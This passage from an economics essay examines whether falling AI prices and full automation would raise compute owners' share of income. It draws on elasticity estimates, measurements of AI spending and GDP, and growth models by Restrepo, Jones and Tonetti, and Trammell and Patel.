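The measured elasticity can differ greatly from the true one. Suppose the true elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and a tenfold price fall reduces compute's share of income from 4% to 1.3%. Meanwhile, AI takes over tasks worth 5% of income, bringing compute's share to 6.3%. An economist who saw only the fall in price and the rise in share would calculate an elasticity of about 1.2. That estimate would summarize the past fairly, but it would predict the future correctly only if automation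 kept pace with falling prices as it had before.

### Why AI may not follow the old estimates

Bontadini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dance video, which requires both dancers and computer code. Software might replace every programmer, but the producer would still need dancers. How much labor's share falls then depends on how easily code can make up for less dancing, for example through elaborate digital backdrops. An elasticity estimated without data on individual tasks combines this substitution between tasks with the replacement of people within each task.

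An AI model that generated convincing dancers would take over the dancing as well as the coding. Dancing would then no longer be a weak link that only people could supply, so data from years when software could write only the code would be of little use for predicting what happened next.

AI could also change which tasks a product requires, as online shopping did when it removed the need for a shop assistant to sell a book. Bontadini and colleagues point out that coordinating tasks is itself a task, which AI may increasingly do. They acknowledge that if AI takes over work that has required human judgment, the elasticities could rise above 1 and labor's share could fall instead of rising. If AI mainly makes research and know-how cheaper while people remain essential for using them, they expect their simulations to get the direction of change right.

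*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to Jones and Tonetti with a related criticism. In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice companies have the strongest incentive to automate whichever tasks are holding them back, since those tasks earn the most. The essay also suggests adding to the model "digital workers" whose numbers would grow with AI investment instead of with the human population.

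Both changes would speed up automation, which would help offset the effect of falling prices on compute owners' share of income. But prices would keep falling. Once AI can do a task that used to be a weak link, further progress makes that task cheap too, and income moves to whatever is still scarce. The essay offers no estimates of how much faster automation would be, and its author concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

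Direct estimates for AI are scarce. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI and jobs in developing countries, found none for Latin America, so it tried elasticities from 0.8 to 1.6. The table applies the main estimates to the earlier example, in which compute starts with 4% of income and becomes ten times cheaper.

| Source | Inputs compared | Elasticity | Compute's share afterwards |
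|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Software and all other inputs | 0.39 | 1.0% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | ICT and all other inputs | 0.82 | 2.7% |
| Eden and Gaggl | ICT and labor | About 1.3 | About 8% |
| *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* | AI and labor | 0.8 to 1.6 (assumed) | 2.6% to about 14% |

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which can spend their research budgets on staff or computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between the two, which would mean that one can very easily replace the other. But a second version of the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that research needs staff and computing in fixed proportions.

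The two versions measure computing in different units. The first uses raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it were replacing staff. The second uses experiments at the scale of the leading models. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, so the same shift in spending looks like companies paying more for something they could not do without.

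The same ambiguity applies to AI's customers. The price may fall sharply for a company satisfied with last year's capabilities, but not at all for one that always needs the best available model.

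## AI prices and spending since 2023

US spending on AI compute grew about sixfold between 2023 and 2025, even though by one estimate the price of a given level of AI performance fell by more than 90% a year. Buyers must have increased their use by more than enough to offset the lower prices, but it is much less clear how much of that increase the lower prices caused.

### How much the US spends on AI compute

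No statistical agency publishes a total for AI compute. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated one by calculating what all the chips would have cost to rent. They started with projections, published in 2024, of how much electricity US data centers would use for AI. They converted that electricity into hours of chip use, based on each chip type's power needs and share of the total stock, then multiplied the hours by the rental price for that type.

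| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing done, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

Spending grew about 2.4-fold each year and the amount of computing about 3.1-fold, so the price of raw computing fell by 23% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent on each type of chip constant, so all of that fall comes from newer chips that do more work per dollar. They overestimate the growth in spending if rents on older chips fell as better ones arrived, and underestimate it if a shortage pushed rents up.

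A second estimate, made from worldwide chip sales as a check on the first, shows even faster growth in global spending, about 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but in both estimates, spending more than doubled each year.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

To measure how fast AI itself got cheaper, Korinek and McKelvey used prices from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The prices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey group models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and follow the price of the cheapest model in each tier. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it first appears, so the arrival of an expensive new model does not count as a price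 increase.

Within tiers, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens each year. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer test questions. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers each year (35 divided by 2.2), which means the price per answer fell by about 94% a year.

Cheaper computing explains little of this. Computing became 23% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.3 and leaves a factor of about 12 for everything else. If the sellers' margins stayed the same, as Korinek and McKelvey assume, the rest comes from models that need less computing to do the same work. Unlike a fall in chip prices, this progress leaves the rent that compute owners receive for an hour of chip time unchanged, but customers need only a twelfth as many hours for the same answers.

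The 94% figure is for the lowest price available, and most customers pay more. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which any company with enough chips can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open-source models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Closed models rarely changed price after launch, and their successors often cost about the same.

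The average price paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025, even though the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers seem to have used much of the progress to buy better models rather than to spend less.

Korinek and McKelvey assume that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two-thirds a year. Together with cheaper computing, this implies that the price index for training output fell by about 73% in 2025. For running and training models combined, their figures imply that output grew 24-fold and the price fell by about 90%.

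### The launch price of leading models

Bontadini and colleagues estimate a much slower decline of 38.5% a year because they follow leading models instead of the cheapest ones. They take the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026, average each model's input and output token prices, and divide by its capability score. They fit a trend to the results, giving full weight to 13 mainstream models and a quarter weight to six expensive ones, whose prices they regard as temporarily high.

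Bontadini and colleagues exclude the other two models. One is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that launched at $1.37 per million tokens, less than a sixth of the price of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They treat it as a one-off shock from a new competitor, but releases like this are what bring the price down in an index of the cheapest models.

With only 19 models left, the annual fall could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 56%. Without the adjustment for capability, the trend is a 24.5% annual fall, but the data are also consistent with no fall.

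A more basic problem with the adjustment is that differences between the scores are meaningful but ratios are not, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI calls the index's scale arbitrary, and chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

When price is divided by score, the size of the quality adjustment depends on where Epoch AI starts its scale. If two models with scores of 130 and 150 cost the same per token, the better one looks 13% cheaper after the adjustment. If the scores were 30 and 50, the gap would still be 20 points, but the better model would look 40% cheaper. At 1,130 and 1,150, it would look less than 2% cheaper.

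The scores that Bontadini and colleagues used also don't seem to match the published scale. Their table implies that GPT-5 scored about 30% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-5's published score of 150 is only 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. If they overstated all gains in capability to the same degree, the corrected figures would show prices falling by about a third a year. Haskel (2026), a co-author, gives a figure of 30% in a short summary of the paper.

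Their reported fall in the capability-adjusted price, from $45 per million tokens to about $8, also needs a correction. The last model in their table, GPT-5.4 Pro, has an adjusted price of about $11. The $8 matches Claude Opus 4.6, released a month earlier. The fitted trend falls from $21 to about $5. The 38.5% rate comes from this trend, so the mismatch in the endpoints does not affect it.

Both indexes rely on posted prices, which large customers may not pay. Partly for this reason, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on AI indicators, omits a series of token prices.

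### What the growth in use says about demand

In 2025, spending grew 2.4-fold while the price of running a model of given quality fell to 6% of its earlier level. Use must therefore have grown by a factor of 2.4 ÷ 0.06, or 40. If the lower price was the only cause, the price elasticity of demand was:

ln(40) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.06) = 3.69 ÷ 2.81 ≈ 1.3

This means that each 1% fall in price raised use by about 1.3%. Price elasticity is not quite the same as the elasticity of substitution, which determines income shares. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, use a formula that connects the two when buyers choose between AI and human work:

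price elasticity = elasticity of substitution − (elasticity of substitution − 1) × AI's share of spending

When AI's share is around 1%, the two are almost equal. An elasticity of 1.3 would match Eden and Gaggl's estimate for ICT and labor, and further price falls would then raise the income share of AI's owners.

But nobody measured the 40-fold growth in use. Korinek and McKelvey's method derives it by dividing spending by price, so the elasticity depends on which price goes into the calculation:

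| Price | Fall in a year | Implied growth in use | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at fixed performance | 94% | 40 times | 1.3 |
| Leading models, adjusted for capability | 38.5% | 3.9 times | 2.8 |
| Raw computing | 23% | 3.1 times | 4.4 |

This calculation gives an elasticity above 1 whenever spending rises while the price falls. If the price falls more slowly, the elasticity has to be higher to explain the same growth in spending. An elasticity of 4.4 for raw computing is hard to believe, which suggests that something other than price was driving demand.

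Spending on AI may have risen for several reasons besides lower prices. Models became able to do work that no earlier model could do at any price. Many people and companies used AI for the first time, and some of them would have done so without a price cut. Perhaps half of the computing went into developing new models, which companies pay for in the hope of future sales.

Suppose these changes would have raised use fourfold in 2025 even at constant prices. Lower prices would then account for only a tenfold increase, and the elasticity would be about 0.8 instead of 1.3. Spending grew 2.4-fold. If use would have grown by more than that at constant prices, the true elasticity was below 1, and the price fall on its own reduced spending. This holds whichever price index is correct.

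Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing companies that offer the same open-source model. When a company charged 1% less than its rivals, its usage was about 1.1% higher. Much of that increase presumably came from customers who switched from another seller of the same model, so a general price cut should raise total usage by less. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers, which may exaggerate how much customers care about price.

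These results suggest that the market's short-run elasticity is below 1. Demirer and colleagues stress that the long-run response could be larger, because companies need time to decide where to use AI. Their estimate also reflects day-to-day price differences among sellers, which are a poor guide to what happens when AI becomes a thousand times cheaper.

Better models could also make demand more sensitive to price. Narayanan and Pace assume that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work rises steadily as AI improves. In their model, price cuts at first reduce AI's share of spending, because AI cannot yet replace people well enough, but later increase it. The assumption is plausible, but they do not test it against data.

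An elasticity of 1.3 therefore summarizes two unusual years and is not a forecast. The growth behind it could not continue for long. If AI's share of GDP kept multiplying by 2.4 every year from 0.8% in 2025, it would pass 100% within six years.

### AI's share of GDP

That 0.8% comes from what Korinek and McKelvey call "AI GDP". They imagine all data centers and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labor from the mainland. The island's GDP is the value of the AI services it sells plus its investment in new models, minus what it buys in.

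| Component | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing used to develop models | $109.6 billion |
| Revenue from AI services | $164.4 billion |
| Electricity | −$11.9 billion |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −$11.0 billion |
| Data center staff | −$0.4 billion |
| **AI GDP** | **$250.7 billion** |

AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of US GDP of roughly $31 trillion, up from about 0.15% in 2023. About $207 billion of that, or 0.7% of US GDP, was rent on compute after paying for electricity and data center staff. The other $44 billion is what model owners and other sellers of AI services kept after paying for staff and the computing that runs their models, but before paying to develop new ones.

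Both amounts are gross. In the earlier example of a chip whose price falls by 30% a year, a fifth of the rental cost was net return. If the same share applied here, compute owners' net income would be about $44 billion, or 0.14% of GDP.

Several of the components are assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey split computing equally between running and developing models, based only on anecdotal evidence. They set revenue at 1.5 times the computing cost of running the models, based on limited data about company margins, and put the staff costs of AI services at a tenth of that cost.

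These choices don't change the result much. AI GDP would be $196 billion (0.6% of GDP) with no markup and $306 billion (1%) with a markup of 2. It would be $233 billion if running models took 30% of computing instead of half, and $268 billion if it took 70%. Chip rents matter more because nearly everything else in the table scales with them. If they were 20% lower, AI GDP would be 21% lower.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate AI GDP in 2023 prices, which gives $31.2 trillion for 2025, about the size of the whole US economy. That is roughly what 2025's AI output would have cost at 2023 prices, but buyers would have bought far less of it then. The figure therefore doesn't measure AI's share of income. Owners receive current dollars, so their share should be measured in current dollars.

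### How the estimates compare with revenue

AI companies report much less revenue than these figures suggest. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from models and applications at $39 billion in 2025, less than a quarter of the $164 billion that Korinek and McKelvey assume for the US alone. Replacing the assumed revenue with $39 billion would halve AI GDP, to about $125 billion or 0.4% of GDP.

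Part of the gap comes from AI that customers do not pay for directly. Korinek and McKelvey count all the computing that runs models, including free chatbots. Some of that computing may earn money in other ways, such as advertising, and some may earn nothing yet. The true figure for 2025 is therefore probably between 0.4% and 0.8%.

There is a similar gap for compute. Worldwide revenue from renting out AI computing was $27 billion, about an eighth of the estimated $219 billion of US spending. If the estimates are right, most of the rest is rent that companies in effect pay themselves for using their own chips.

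Chip makers' revenue is still far ahead of every other layer's, but Bontadini and colleagues expect the other layers to grow faster through 2035:

| Layer | 2025 | 2035 (projected) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $180 billion | $1,100 billion | 6 times |
| Cloud AI infrastructure | $27 billion | $715 billion | 26 times |
| Tools | $6.4 billion | $77 billion | 12 times |
| Models | $20 billion | $470 billion | 24 times |
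| Applications | $19 billion | $650 billion | 34 times |

In these projections, chip makers' share of the combined revenue falls from 71% to 37% as chip buyers start to earn back what they spent. Cloud revenue grows by about 39% a year, far more slowly than compute spending has grown recently. Bontadini and colleagues base these numbers largely on industry forecasts and present them as an illustration of scale.

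### Spending in 2026

If US compute spending grew 2.4-fold again in 2026, it would reach about $530 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. There is no official figure to check this against. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues wrote that AI investment was still growing rapidly. They found that software and computer equipment had contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. Equipment imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

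Official data can show the direction of AI spending better than its level. The capital spending of the largest technology companies includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out many of the data centers they lease. Construction statistics cover the buildings but not the chips inside them, which are worth more. Equipment statistics cover the chips but also include ordinary office computers. Some researchers count all spending above the pre-2023 trend as AI spending, but this method becomes less reliable with each year that passes.

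Company accounts also point to rapid growth, though the nearly fourfold rise in Anthropic's compute spending mentioned earlier is probably well above the average.

AI prices may not keep falling as fast. Soto and colleagues point to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as a growing constraint on supply. Korinek and McKelvey note that compute has been getting more expensive, and they suggest that as AI becomes able to do more human work, customers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. The price of AI might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in its use would add more directly to its owners' income.

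## If AI can do all work, does compute earn nearly everything?

If AI can do a job, the person doing it cannot earn much more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy where this is true of every job and concludes that compute's share of income would approach 100%. His argument is the strongest case for a rising share because it doesn't depend on a monopoly or a shortage of chips, though it does require AI to be capable of every essential task.

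### Restrepo's model

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, makes two assumptions. Some finite amount of compute can eventually do any work that a person can do, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). And the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. For each task:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one hour)

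Suppose an economy produces only contracts, and each contract takes an hour of drafting and an hour of negotiating. People can work 100 hours in total. Replacing an hour of drafting takes 2 units of compute, and replacing an hour of negotiating takes 8.

| What compute can do | Units of compute | Contracts produced | Workers' income, in contracts | Compute owners' income | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
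| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Drafting only | 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Both tasks | 1,200 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Both tasks | 9,200 | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8% |
| Both tasks | 99,200 | 10,000 | 80 | 9,920 | 0.8% |

When compute can only draft, people spend all their time negotiating and the economy makes 100 contracts. Drafting them takes 200 units of compute. The other 1,000 units are idle, so competition among their owners drives the price of compute to zero.

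Once compute can also negotiate, 10 units can produce a whole contract, so each unit is worth a tenth of one. An hour of human negotiating saves 8 units and therefore earns 0.8 of a contract. That wage stays the same however much compute the economy adds. In general:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

labor's share = compute needed to replace all workers ÷ (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

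A is the output from one unit of compute. In the third row, A is 0.1, and replacing all workers would take 800 units of compute. Output is therefore 0.1 × (1,200 + 800) = 200 contracts, and the labor share is 800 ÷ 2,000, or 40%.

In the example, people can't protect their share of income by specializing in what they do best. They specialize in negotiating, because an hour of it saves four times as much compute as an hour of drafting. But if only people negotiated, the economy could never make more than 100 contracts. To keep growing, it must also use compute for negotiating, and then compute sets the price of negotiating.

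Restrepo allows some work to stay human. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or literature, which the economy can keep growing without expanding. AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. There may be some supplementary work that only people do, but they cannot charge more for it than the cost of the compute that could replace them. In this case, the formula gives an upper limit on labor's share of income.

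If AI also does scientific research, each unit of compute produces more over time. Wages then rise along with technology, but labor's share still goes to zero because the amount of compute grows faster than the number of people.

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In the example, they earn 80 contracts instead of 50. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's workers start from partial automation, and that moving from there to full automation could make them worse off. This happens in the example, where workers' income falls from 100 contracts to 80 once compute can negotiate.

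### Piketty's prediction and its critics

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel suggest that it may continue because owners reinvest what they earn. They revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that capital's share of income tends to rise as the rich accumulate more capital.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating more machines than workers can use lowers capital's share. A third hammer, for example, adds little when people have only two hands. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labor rather than capital, which suggests that labor has been the limiting input. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that can each do a worker's job, making the robots 1% more efficient would add ten times as much output as making the workers 1% more efficient.

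Full automation would remove this limit. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a world in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Additional robots would then be useful even without more people to operate them, and robot owners' share of income would rise toward 100%.

Rognlie had already raised an objection to Piketty that applies to the years before full automation. More saving raises capital's net share only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 after subtracting depreciation, and the net elasticity is always lower than the gross one. With two inputs and constant returns to scale:

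net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net income share ÷ gross income share)

In the earlier example, compute had a gross share of 10% and a net share of about 2.2%. With those shares, more saving would raise the net share only if the gross elasticity were above 4.6, far higher than the estimates for software and ICT. If compute grows because chips get cheaper, the net share rises as long as the gross elasticity is above 1, because cheaper chips also cost less to replace.

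Replacement costs reduce compute owners' share of income even under full automation. When the contract economy makes 1,000 contracts, compute earns 920 of them, a gross share of 92%. If four-fifths of that only replaces lost value, as in the earlier chip example, owners keep 184 contracts. Workers earn 80, so labor's share of net income is still about 30%.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies to Trammell and Patel that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% and stay there instead of reaching 100%. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus the reward they require for waiting. If those are 30% and 3% a year, investors need a return of at least 33% a year to add more machines, no matter how many there already are.

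Suppose a $100 machine earns $60 a year while machines are scarce, and its earnings fall toward $25 as owners add machines. Owners stop adding them when earnings reach $33. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, capital's share would then be 25 ÷ 33, or 76%. Labor's share would go to zero only if the machine could always earn more than $33.

The weakness in this argument is that Albrecht holds the price of machines constant, whereas AI chips lose value mostly because equally good ones get cheaper. If the $100 machine costs $70 a year later, earnings of $25 are a 36% return, enough to attract new investment. If progress stopped and prices stopped falling, the chips would also stop becoming obsolete. Investors would then need a return of only about 8%, using Albrecht's figure of 5% for physical decay.

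Albrecht also says that labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. Restrepo's model is a counterexample, because negotiators still earn 0.8 of a contract an hour even though compute can substitute perfectly for them. But Albrecht is right that returns must eventually fall if production needs land or some other input that machines cannot make or replace.

### The last tasks

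Restrepo's result depends on compute being able to do every essential task, and Jones and Tonetti show how much the outcome can depend on the last few. They simulate an economy in which research improves machines much faster than it improves people, and better machines speed up research. In their March 2026 draft, they lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks from 0.5 to 0.3, then compare three futures that differ only in how good machines become at the tasks that suit them least.

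| Tasks left to people | Capital's share in the long run | Growth in income per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Accelerates until income becomes infinite |
| A fraction that shrinks toward zero but never gets there | About 36% | About 19% a year |
| About 3% of tasks, permanently | 0% | About 0.5% a year |

In the last of these scenarios, machines do 97% of tasks but their owners earn almost nothing from them, for the same reason that owners of compute earned nothing in the contract economy when it could only draft contracts. Growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 3% of tasks.

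The middle future is perhaps the most surprising. People do a vanishing fraction of tasks and still receive about 64% of income. Capital's share settles at:

1 ÷ (μ × (1 − elasticity))

The parameter μ measures how steeply machines' advantage over people declines across the last tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, the reported capital share of 36% corresponds to a μ of about 3.9. (The March draft lists μ as 3.46, which would give 41%, and a related parameter as 3.93, so the two values are probably swapped.) Capital's share would settle at 71% if μ were 2 and at 24% if μ were 6.

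Jones and Tonetti choose μ to fit US data on automation and capital's share since 1950, so they use the tasks machines have already taken over to predict how hard the remaining ones will be. This is a reasonable starting point, but we may learn little from the history of threshing grain and welding cars about how well AI will eventually care for patients or run companies.

The growth figures are also fragile. In the January draft, growth in the middle future accelerated without limit instead of leveling off at 19%, but the three outcomes for capital's share were nearly identical in both drafts.

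Restrepo's economy resembles the first future, but he would reject the claim that any permanently human task is enough to produce the third. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. If the economy can grow without a task, labor's share will still go to zero even if only people ever do that task. Thompson and colleagues go further and suggest defining AGI more loosely, as AI that can do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. A task therefore protects labor's share only if it can't be automated and the economy can't grow without it.

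The same logic applies to individual jobs. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their work, and automating it can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over all of their tasks.

Jones and Tonetti think some tasks will likely stay human for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports. Automating the rewiring mostly requires better robots. Whether the other tasks are automated depends partly on whether people insist on a human.

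### Paying for human work

Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for the missing "human touch". He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. They probably wouldn't, but Thompson and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't work for sports, where human struggle and achievement are part of what the audience pays for.

Trammell takes up this question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a simple model in which a mild preference for human services is enough to raise labor's share to 100%. A consumer's satisfaction is:

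10 × (1 − e^(−machine-made goods)) + (1 − e^(−human services))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and consumers won't pay more for any of them than the next one would add. If the supply of human services stays at 1 unit, labor's share of spending rises from 9% when there is 1 unit of machine-made goods to 52% when there are 5 and 99% when there are 10.

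In Trammell's model, robots can build more robots without human help while consumers still want to hear human singers. Most growth models rule out this possibility because they assume that the economy produces one general good, which people can either consume or turn into machines. If making that good requires no labor, then neither does making anything people buy.

He nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero, mainly because machines will keep producing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their money on songs. But people have since invented cars and smartphones to spend it on. Coca-Cola's original drink has similarly fallen from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as companies introduced new sodas.

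Human services also take time to enjoy. If machines offer much better ways to spend an evening, people may not go to a concert even if the ticket is free. And people may never get enough of some machine-made products, such as extra years of life or weapons better than a rival's.

The most direct evidence Trammell cites, a 2023 study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Labor's share of income fell anyway as the country got richer, because technology created more uses for capital. This shows that technology can outweigh the effect of a taste for labor-intensive goods, though few of those goods are valuable because a human made them. Spending on the arts, entertainment and recreation is only 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6%. Human performers would have to earn a vastly larger share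 of GDP to replace the income that other workers lose.

Trammell acknowledges that human identity may be harder to replace than a brand of soda. Even so, labor's share could stay above zero while a few star athletes and musicians earn most of it, leaving typical workers with very little.

### Land, energy and materials

If labor's share does fall to zero, the income need not go to compute owners. Trammell lists things that could stay scarce, including natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts and flight paths for private jets. Any of them could in principle earn a large share of income if machines were cheap and abundant.

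Restrepo's formula leaves out inputs such as land and minerals, so doubling compute and human skill doubles output even if the supply of those inputs stays the same. Thompson and colleagues object that rare earth minerals, for example, could limit growth even if AI did all the work. Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could also replace materials, space and energy.

Restrepo agrees that his guarantee about wages fails if other inputs are scarce, because people who wanted to live without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both. For physical work, he also counts energy as part of "compute", so some of the income his model assigns to compute would go to the owners of power plants.

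Korinek and McKelvey estimate that electricity made up only about 5% of US spending on AI compute in 2025. If everything else became ten times cheaper and the electricity bill for the same work stayed the same, electricity's share would rise to about 36%. After another tenfold fall in those other costs, it would be about 85%. More efficient chips would slow this shift because they need less electricity for the same work, and a power shortage would speed it up.

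Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income today and see few signs that this share is rising. They think it could stay low for a long time but would presumably rise to 100% if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. They count natural resources as capital, so in their scenario capital's share reaches 100% and stays there even as the share going to chips and data centers falls to zero.

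Compute owners could avoid some of this loss by buying land and power plants early. They would then earn the income as owners of land and energy, and anyone else who had bought the same assets would earn as much from them.

### How long the transition could take

Restrepo illustrates labor's decline with an estimate that total computing capacity could reach 10^54 operations per second in the very long run, but today's capacity is a more useful comparison. He puts that at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all today's computers.

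At the growth rate of 1980 to 2007, when capacity rose a thousandfold, machines would take about 44 to 62 years to catch up. If capacity tripled every year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate US AI computing did from 2023 to 2025, they would take 10 to 14 years. Labor's share could then be at most 50%, and at most 9% after another tenfold increase in compute. These dates are very rough, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to replace a person, and physical work also requires robots.

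If better algorithms halve the compute needed for every task, labor's share falls as much as if the amount of compute had doubled. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45.

They warn that both kinds of progress could slow. Ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. If costs stop falling while people are still cheaper for many tasks, investors may never build enough compute to replace them.

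A study of tasks that computer vision could already do found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. The price of a given level of performance from language models has recently fallen much faster, by about 94% a year in the estimate discussed earlier, so the same delay may not apply to office work.

The type of delay affects what compute owners earn during the transition. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that the value of each unit of compute starts high and declines as owners add more. Wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful but AI still lacks some abilities, a breakthrough can suddenly raise the value of compute and cut wages. In the contract economy, a unit of compute is worth nothing until AI learns to negotiate, when its value jumps to a tenth of a contract.

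Jones and Tonetti simulate a slow and a fast transition. In the slow transition, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US private business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be under constant growth. In the fast transition, all machines improve at the pace of the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

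In his May 2026 slides, Jones raises the fast version's growth rate for 2040 to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls even this too slow and predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes. But the fast version in the March draft starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the historical trend, so the economy is already behind that version's projections.

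AI researchers have given much later dates for full automation. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. But the researchers answered before AI could do most of what it does today.

Whether capital's share reaches 100%, 36% or zero depends on the last tasks. The choice between the slow and fast versions affects only how soon it gets there. We may learn little about those tasks from early data. In the slow version, growth follows almost the same path in all three futures for about 75 years.

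## What the history of markups and profits shows

Restrepo's argument for a rising share does not depend on market power, but owners with market power can also gain by lowering their prices more slowly than their costs fall.

Suppose a company sells 1 million units of computing at $10 each, and each unit costs $8 to produce. Better technology then cuts the cost to $2. The company's rivals are weak, so it lowers its price only to $4, and sales double. Customers now spend $8 million in total instead of $10 million. But the company's income after production costs doubles, from $2 million to $4 million, because its markup has risen from 1.25 to 2. With strong competition, the price would have fallen close to $2, and most of that income would have gone to customers.

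A product's share of spending can therefore shrink while its owners' profits grow. Economists disagree about how much this has happened in the US since 1980.

### How economists estimate markups

Company accounts show total costs, but not the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated it from spending on inputs that a company can adjust quickly, such as materials and production workers:

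markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ variable costs)

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1% more variable inputs. Suppose a company has an output elasticity of 0.85, sales of $100 million and variable costs of $60 million. To produce 1% more, it needs about 1.18% more inputs, which cost $706,000. At the current price, the extra output is worth $1 million. Dividing $1 million by $706,000 gives a markup of about 1.42.

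This method assumes that companies minimize their costs, but it needs no assumptions about customers or how companies compete. Researchers must decide which costs are variable. De Loecker and colleagues used "cost of goods sold", an accounting category that covers the direct costs of production.

They applied the method to publicly traded US companies, which employ about 29% of private-sector workers. The average markup, weighted by sales, fell from 1.34 in the 1960s to 1.21 in 1980, then rose to 1.61 in 2016. The median markup hardly changed. Almost all the increase came from companies with high markups, and the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5.

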